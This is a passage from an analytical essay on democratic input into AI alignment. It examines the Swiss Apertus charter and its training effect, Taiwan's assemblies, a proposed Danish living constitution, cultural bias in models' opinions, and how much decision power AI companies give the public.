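The researchers then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through Prolific and an ETH laboratory, and used the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and said how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "always not". The reported average agreement is 97.3%, although the report's figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%. Support was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article that tells the AI not to give licensed advice in fields such as medicine and law. These three agreement figures leave out people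 who were neutral or unsure. With them included, about 91% agreed on average.

The survey was too imprecise to justify Hernández-Cano and colleagues' confidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". Article 3 has nine clauses, on matters from cultural differences to text descriptions of images, and respondents gave one answer for all nine. Someone who accepted eight clauses and disliked the ninth would probably have answered "usually". Most people anywhere would also agree that a chatbot should be accurate and avoid harm, and nobody surveyed people in another country about the same articles for comparison.

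In a second task, the residents ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and sound reasoning well ahead of everything else. They ranked Article 7, the most distinctively Swiss part of the charter, among the lowest, below parts that could have come from any country.

Respondents could rate and rank the articles but not rewrite them or propose their own. The survey had at most what Vrydagh, writing about citizens' panels, calls "continuous" influence, because it supported an existing text.

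### How Apertus learned to answer controversial questions

The researchers used the charter in training and documented the process in unusual detail. They first had Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, rate how far the answer to each training prompt would depend on a person's ideology. A multiplication problem scores 0, while a question about whether parents should be able to withdraw their children from parts of the curriculum scores 3. The sorting was rough, with the best version matching 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52% of prompts.

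After adding prompts from two other datasets, the researchers had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others. One of these datasets was PRISM, the collection of conversations with people born in 75 countries. The researchers used the questions that PRISM's participants had asked about values and controversies, but not their ratings of the answers, so the participants influenced which prompts Apertus was trained on but not which answers it was trained to prefer.

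For the controversial prompts, five language models wrote answers while playing a variety of characters, one of which was based on the charter. Apertus added ten more answers. Qwen3-32B then read the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. The score was an average of those numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, if it put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the score was 7.4.

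Training did not use these scores directly. It used each answer's rank among the ten that Apertus had written for the same prompt:

rank = (number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher) / 10

An answer that scored at least as well as eight of the ten had a rank of 0.8, and training made high-ranked answers more likely. Training on the uncontroversial prompts was similar, but a ready-made reward model scored the answers without the charter.

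The researchers checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse, with wrong facts, typing errors or missing parts, and checking whether its scores fell. This is a fair test of whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge can handle the cases the charter is meant for, such as deciding which of two well-written answers on immigration is more neutral.

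The charter was also the subject of 226 of the about 4.2 million example answers used to train Apertus, and the standing instructions that the team recommends for chatbots include a summary of it. A user who notices that Apertus presents several viewpoints can't tell whether this comes from training or from those instructions.

### The charter in Apertus 1.5

The next version, Apertus 1.5, was released on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Its training ended with a separate stage for the charter, which makes the charter's effect easier to measure. In that stage, the model answered a prompt, and a judge compared the answer with the charter and wrote advice on how to follow it more closely. The researchers then worked out how the model would have responded if it had seen the advice, and trained it to respond that way without the advice. The stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours of computing.

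*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the model followed the charter before and after each stage. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Training stage | 8-billion version | 70-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| General preference training, without the charter | +22.5 | +21.3 |
| Charter training | +9.9 | Not in the released model; +2.4 in a later test |

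General training, which rewarded qualities such as helpfulness, raised the charter score more than twice as much as training on the charter itself. This makes sense if much of the charter describes what any good chatbot does. Training on the charter added a further 9.9 points, which is the best evidence that the document changed the model, since the versions before and after differ only in that stage. But the model's score on a general test of chat quality rose by 10 points in the same stage, so some of the gain may have come from receiving detailed advice of any kind. Repeating the stage with a judge that wasn't given the charter would show how much of the gain depended on the charter.

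The team also had to weigh the charter against other goals. It left the charter stage out of the larger model because the model's maths scores had dropped, and only after the release traced the drop to a mismatch in technical settings. For the smaller model, the charter training worked better when the model criticised its own answers, but this lowered maths performance by about 3%, so the team used an outside judge instead. Both decisions are reasonable engineering choices, but they show that a public could write an entire charter and still have no control over how strongly a developer trains on it.

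The public has not yet helped to write the charter for Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's model. In 2025 Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that the initiative planned to open the charter to other institutions and communities through a "democratized process". In May 2026 the project's co-lead described the charter as "our current view" in a talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), and said that Apertus learns its behaviour without direct human feedback. In one of the slides, Schlag criticises the way a few people decide models' behaviour behind closed doors. Publishing the charter addresses the secrecy, but only a few people have written it so far.

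EPFL's announcement *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says that the new version incorporates feedback from the first release. The improvements it lists are capabilities such as understanding images. Neither the talk nor the announcement mentions a public revision of the charter, and Xu and colleagues cite the first version's report as the source of the charter they used.

### Taiwan's assemblies and TAIDE

TAIDE is a Taiwanese government project that adapts open models to traditional Chinese and to Taiwanese material. Advocates of Taiwan's alignment assemblies have said that the results influenced TAIDE. This is plausible because the same government ran both. But the digital ministry held the assemblies, while the National Science and Technology Council was responsible for TAIDE, so someone would have had to pass any recommendations between them.

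Good evidence that an assembly influenced TAIDE's training would be a TAIDE guideline, dataset or test that names the assembly's recommendation and is dated after it. Statements by advocates can't replace such a document. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with the ministry on the 2023 assembly, expected the results to enter policy, but a government can adopt a policy on AI without retraining a model. The project that vTaiwan ran with an OpenAI grant was separate. Even a well-documented link would show input only from people in Taiwan, not from several countries.

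### Denmark's proposed living constitution

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, proposes a more ambitious process for a national model. Citizens would continually suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of developers and randomly selected citizens would decide which to include. The first draft would use existing material, including a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked their values, and would have to stay within European law.

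The most original part is how the constitution would treat disagreement. The committee would mark each provision in one of three ways:

- *Settled*, if discussion produces a text without serious objections.
- *Contested*, if people still disagree after informed discussion, the disagreement is about values and not facts, and it follows a division between groups.
- *Underdetermined*, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the laws of two countries conflict.

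If Danes disagreed about whether a council's chatbot should answer immigrants in their first language or encourage them to use Danish, the constitution would include both the majority's wording and the minority's, with equal standing and a note of who supported each. The same committee would draft both, so that poor writing doesn't weaken the minority's case. In the American vote of 2023, by contrast, statements that divided people were left out.

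A chatbot still has to answer the immigrant in some language. Beltoft and colleagues would let the developer choose whether to present both positions, use the majority's wording by default, or pass the question to a person. This is sensible, since different subjects need different treatment. But on subjects where people disagree, it leaves the decision they care about most to the developer.

So far the researchers have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with no real citizens and no trained model. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some citizens are malicious and try to get harmful provisions adopted. The researchers count a run as a success if at least 90% of adopted provisions are harmless. At least 95% of runs succeed as long as no more than 55% of citizens are malicious. If the malicious citizens instead flood the committee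 with false claims of disagreement, the limit is 80%.

These figures depend heavily on one assumption, that every developer on the committee is honest. In the simulation, an honest member votes for a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and a malicious member votes for it 95% of the time. With 22 malicious members, the expected number of votes in favour is

22 × 0.95 + 28 × 0.15 = 25.1

which is just enough to pass. Citizens have only 25 seats, so the attackers need nearly all of them. If developers held three-quarters of the seats, the attackers could never reach 22, and the constitution would be safe however malicious the public was. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this protection reduces citizens' power. The simulation also can't address a developer who listens politely and changes nothing, which has been the more common problem in practice. They call this "participation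 washing" and admit that it is hard to prevent by design.

Even in the runs without malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting for a decision at the end, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had been added to the constitution. Citizens submitted 20 proposals per round, which was all the committee could handle, so every challenge to an existing provision added to the queue. The backlog could be worse in a real country, which would have far more than the 1,000 citizens in these runs.

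### Why the link to training is easier for a national project

The table applies the four questions to each project.

| Project | Publics of several countries? | Adopted because of them? | Trained on? | Effect measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Yes, but they wrote examples more than views | Yes, as a dataset | Yes, except Wolof | Not against a model trained without the volunteers' examples |
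| Apertus | No, Swiss residents only | No, researchers had already written the charter | Yes | For the charter, not for the public's part in it |
| Taiwan | No | Advocates say so | Not documented | No |
| Denmark | No | Not yet | No | Only in a simulation |

Apertus got further on training and measurement than most of the company-led consultations, partly because a national project has already settled whose views should count. A company that sells one assistant in many countries has to reconcile the views of different publics, while the developers of a Danish model answer to one public and one legal system. Beltoft and colleagues argue that companies design their models for use everywhere, which leaves them "fully accountable nowhere".

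Another reason is that the Apertus team wrote the charter, built the judge and trained the model itself, so nobody had to persuade another department, as someone proposing a change to OpenAI's Model Spec must.

Part of the difference may only be that outsiders can see more of how Apertus was trained. The Apertus team publishes the smaller model from before and after the charter stage, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the comparison. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for OpenAI's 19-country survey.

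National projects also make the problem easier by consulting only a small part of the world, even though people elsewhere use their models. People had downloaded Apertus more than 2.7 million times by May 2026, according to Schlag, and its licence allows anyone to use it. A Kenyan who asks it about political reform may get an answer shaped by a Swiss preference for steady, careful steps. Aya largely avoids this conflict because its contributors worked in different languages. An example in Telugu mainly teaches the model how to answer in Telugu, so people in one country could influence the replies they would receive without overriding the preferences of people in another.

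## Who was represented and who made the final decision

A company that sells one assistant worldwide usually can't keep each country's influence separate in this way, so it matters more whom the company consults and whether it can overrule them. The table compares six exercises on both points.

| Exercise | Countries | Participants outside Europe and North America | Languages | Recruitment | Who chose the questions | Who could reject the result |
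|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American constitution, 2023 | 1 | None | English | Survey company, only people who followed AI | Anthropic and CIP, though participants added statements | Anthropic |
| PRISM, 2023 | 75 (by birth) | Under 60% | English | Crowdworkers | Mostly the participants | Any developer |
| Meta's forums on chatbots and agents, 2023 and 2024 | 4, then 5 | About a quarter, then all | National languages, then English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic | YouGov's survey panel in 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Meta |
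| Global Dialogues, since 2025 | 55 to 69 per round | At least about two-thirds | AI helps with translation | Prolific | CIP | Any developer |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | 19 | Under two-thirds | English, but reasons in any language | English readers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 159 | About 41% | 70 | Claude users who volunteered | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Latin America counts here as outside North America. The share for the Global Dialogues is estimated from Hadfield and Konya's index. Their score of 0.83 for continents means about 17% of the sample would have to come from a different continent to match the world's population. Roughly 85% of the world's people live outside Europe and North America, so at least about two-thirds of the participants must also have lived outside those two regions.

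### Whose opinions models reflect by default

Models' answers are closer to some countries' opinions than to others' before a developer consults anyone. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test, in which five GPT models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

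The answers from Anthropic's model could differ widely even from those of the countries it matched most closely. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model assigned about a 1% probability to the economy, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When the researchers asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers still resembled Americans' more than Russians'.

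The model's constitution already included a few principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, though most of its human feedback came from North Americans. Durmus and colleagues didn't test a version without those principles, so the principles may have helped a little, but they weren't enough to make the model answer like people who live in other cultures.

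Newer models have the same problem. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using 13 combinations of language and country. They scored the gap between a model's answer and local people's answers from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4 the gap was about 0.34 when they asked in English, and asking in the local language made it slightly larger. Telling the model where the user lived reduced the gap by 2%, while asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it by 21%. GPT-5.4 can therefore predict people's opinions better than it adapts to them. (The gap could hardly fall to zero, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole country's range of opinion.)

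Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice instead of opinions. The prompts described ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users in ten countries. On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than local survey answers would suggest. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but the advice for Japan was less individualist than Japanese survey answers.

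The size of these gaps means little, because the two sides of the comparison measure different things. For example, Jeripity Venkata compared the scores two other models gave the advice on arranged marriage with what people in each country think of divorce. *Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) objects more broadly that values surveys can't show how culture affects what people want from a particular AI system. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to refuse an arranged marriage may already disagree with most of their neighbours.

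*Perceived (Mis)alignment in generative Artificial Intelligence Varies Across Cultures* reports on representative samples totaling 6,362 people in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Germany, the United States and Britain. People in the Western countries felt that AI fell further short of what they wanted, while people in the Eastern countries were more trusting. People may judge a chatbot mainly by what they expected of it, rather than by how closely its answers to a values survey would match their own. If so, a developer that waited for complaints would hear mostly from people in Western countries.

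For the cross-cultural pilot survey in *Pluralistic AI Alignment*, Alavi, Flek and Mai (2025) asked users how well AI systems match their values and whether they would give up some accuracy for a better match. Developers already make this trade-off, as the Apertus team did when it prioritised maths performance over one method of training on its charter.

### How participants lose influence

Consultation could correct these leanings, but people from outside Europe and North America can take part in large numbers and still have little effect on the result.

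OpenAI's survey and PRISM both required English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased its sample. MIT Sloan (2025) reports that models give culturally different answers to the same prompt in different languages, and Zhang and colleagues found that some models' answers lean more towards tradition and security in Hindi. An Indian who ranks answers in English is therefore judging somewhat different answers from those a person using Hindi would get.

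Online recruitment mostly reaches educated people in cities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that PRISM recruited crowdworkers and had representative samples only in the United States and Britain. The Global Dialogues and the Indian half of Meta's forum on AI glasses also reached few rural people.

Reaching the others takes more work than translating a web page. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a test of six survey formats with 315 people in four rural districts of northern India where few women can read and ordinary text surveys work badly. Local women who work as community health volunteers advised the researchers on the voice, forms of address and dialect to use. Each of the 21 volunteer interviewers surveyed 15 people, so a sample of 1,000 would need about 67 interviewers. That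 would be cheap for a large AI company, but much slower than an online panel.

People also lose influence when someone elsewhere writes the questions. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviewed surveys used in AI research and governance. In 85% of the papers, the researchers hadn't gone through the questions with people from the countries they were studying. People who gave feedback on the reviewers' own pilot survey interpreted its questions in different ways.

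The choice of answers matters just as much, since people can't pick a traditional answer if nobody offers them one. OpenAI deliberately varied the answers in its survey, but its own researchers decided which opinions were realistic. A Kenyan participant could rank the four answers and explain the ranking, but couldn't add another answer.

Organisers often keep only the preferences that most participants share. OpenAI focused on these in 2025, and the American vote on an AI constitution favoured principles that different groups agreed on. In a sample of 1,000 people that includes 40 Kenyans, a preference can have 86% support even if no Kenyan holds it, as long as 90% of the others do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of PRISM, warns that combining everyone's preferences in one reward model risks "algorithmic erasure" of minority views.

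Some methods preserve more disagreement. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research in which modelling each rater separately recovered minority views that a majority vote would have lost. Bell and colleagues also tried to preserve disagreement by grouping PRISM participants' statements proportionally. But they then scored the resulting principles by how central they were, as a rough measure of consensus, and kept the highest-scoring ones. This selection could remove the unusual views that the grouping had protected.

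### Consultation without power

Better samples wouldn't give participants control over what a company does next. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts about public participation. They sent 47 personal invitations, and everyone they interviewed worked in North America or Europe. The companies had tried only a few participation projects, which gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

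The interviewees said that participation cost a lot, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies had little reason to publish what they learned. Two interviewees said that companies often consult experts instead of ordinary people, as Anthropic later did with scholars and clergy. One practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

The sample is small, but Groves and colleagues chose many of the interviewees for their interest in participation, so those interviewees should have known of any successful projects. The findings are also old, as the interviews ended in January 2023, before any exercise in the table. Interviewees thought consulting people about general-purpose AI was especially hard because its uses are so varied. Later organisers have partly solved this by asking about particular chatbot replies or actions by an AI agent.

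Some interviewees worried about "participation washing", or consulting people to look responsible while giving them no real influence. Critics add that it can amount to free labour, especially when a company seeks out disadvantaged groups. Among the later cases, this criticism fits Meta's better than OpenAI's. Meta reported a consensus on chatbots' memory but left out the condition participants liked best, that users could delete their history. OpenAI published its participants' responses and two popular requests it had turned down, which a company interested only in publicity could have withheld.

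*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a more precise test, the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much power an organisation hands over. The table applies the levels to a rule on political persuasion.

| Level | What the public controls | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes it alone |
| 1 | Advice | The company interprets the public's recommendations as it likes |
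| 2 | A finished decision | The public's rule takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under criteria set beforehand |
| 3 | A binding decision | The public's rule takes effect if it is legal and technically possible |
| 4 | Binding decisions that start automatically | The public reviews the rule whenever, for example, a new model is due for release |
| 5 | The process itself | The public also decides when and how to hold such reviews |

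Ovadya and colleagues put both the American constitution and Meta's forums at level 1. By their definitions, OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's interviews are also level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 in 2023 and kept its veto by announcing in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject one.

Groves and colleagues sort methods of consultation using an older scale, Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. They put surveys at the bottom and deliberation near the top, so Meta's forums would rank far above OpenAI's survey. The Democracy Levels describe these cases better because both companies kept full control. OpenAI's survey also led to a change that outsiders can find in a published document, while the evidence that Meta's forums had an effect comes from Meta itself.

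Ovadya and colleagues warn that making a decision binding can be risky when participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. They therefore assess not only the level but also the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the result, and public trust. If OpenAI had made its 2025 survey binding, the third of participants who lived in the United States would have had a large say in rules for everyone else.

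### Reasons for keeping a veto

Developers have good reasons, most obviously safety, not to adopt whatever the public prefers. Bell and colleagues point out that ratings of everyday conversations reveal little about serious dangers, which rarely come up in them. People who explained their choices between ordinary replies mostly wrote about directness and helpfulness. PRISM's participants, who described in general terms how AI should behave, mentioned safety and fairness much more often. A developer therefore has a strong case for overriding a rule inferred from ordinary ratings, but a weaker one if people have considered the danger and still want the rule.

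The law also limits what a company can adopt, but this justifies only a narrow veto. Even level 3 makes an exception for rules that a company can't legally follow, and the company can name the law that prevents it. OpenAI didn't give legal limits as its reason for turning down tailored political content and erotica.

OpenAI was worried about large-scale political targeting. Someone ranking replies to one voter's request has little reason to think about a campaign that sends thousands of them. But organisers can explain such risks, and people do change their minds after briefing and discussion, as Indian participants did in Meta's forum on AI glasses. If respondents overlook a harm, that is mostly a reason to brief them and ask again. It supports a lasting company veto only where the company can't safely explain the danger, such as how a particular answer would help someone make a weapon.

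OpenAI also says that its sample was small relative to the world's population, but population size has little effect on the accuracy of a random sample. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether it is drawn from Kenya or the whole world. The main problems are that OpenAI's participants weren't chosen at random and that most countries had very few of them. Recruiting more people would solve only the second problem.

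A company's veto can protect people whom a consultation left out. Because the American vote wasn't binding, Anthropic could keep its principles about non-Western audiences until it replaced the whole list. But people outside the United States had to rely on the company's judgement and had no say if it changed its mind.

Bachmann and colleagues want to prevent technical arguments from overriding the public's input. They propose deciding democratically how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage of development, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council and the experts. The proposal also doesn't settle when a company may refuse the result. The company could publish its grounds for a veto before a survey starts, so that outsiders could check whether it kept to them.

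Another objection to collective control is that users could choose how their own chatbot behaves. OpenAI offers some personalisation for this reason. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most decisions, but not those that affect other people. Choosing a blunt or gentle tone mostly affects the user, but using a chatbot to send each voter a different campaign message affects everyone in the election.

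Others would leave such decisions to governments. Ovadya and colleagues reply that regulation is slow, AI crosses borders and some governments are undemocratic. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* calls for both regulation and public participation, on the grounds that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty". Regulation could also help participation by requiring companies to publish their response to a consultation.

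### Whether developers have adopted democratic methods

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of research on AI and blockchains, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write that efforts to democratise alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". They suggest that companies have little incentive to share control of their models, and that even companies with unusual governance structures have come under pressure to put profits first.

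This is a fair description of the methods, since every company in the table kept the final decision and none has promised to be bound by a future consultation. But Allen and colleagues base their judgement mainly on the American constitution, OpenAI's grants and research at Google DeepMind on using models to write consensus statements. They don't discuss what happened to the public's suggestions afterwards. Anthropic trained Claude 3 on a principle about disability that came from the American vote, and OpenAI changed the wording of its Model Spec after the 19-country survey. Companies have therefore adopted some of the public's suggestions, but the companies chose which ones.

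Companies can accept limits on their control, too. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, and its rulings on individual posts are binding. Ovadya and colleagues put these rulings at level 4, although the board wasn't designed to represent the public and its advice on wider policy isn't binding. A company could try something similar with one part of a chatbot's rules. The framework allows a binding decision to expire after a fixed period, such as two years, so the company wouldn't have to give up control permanently.
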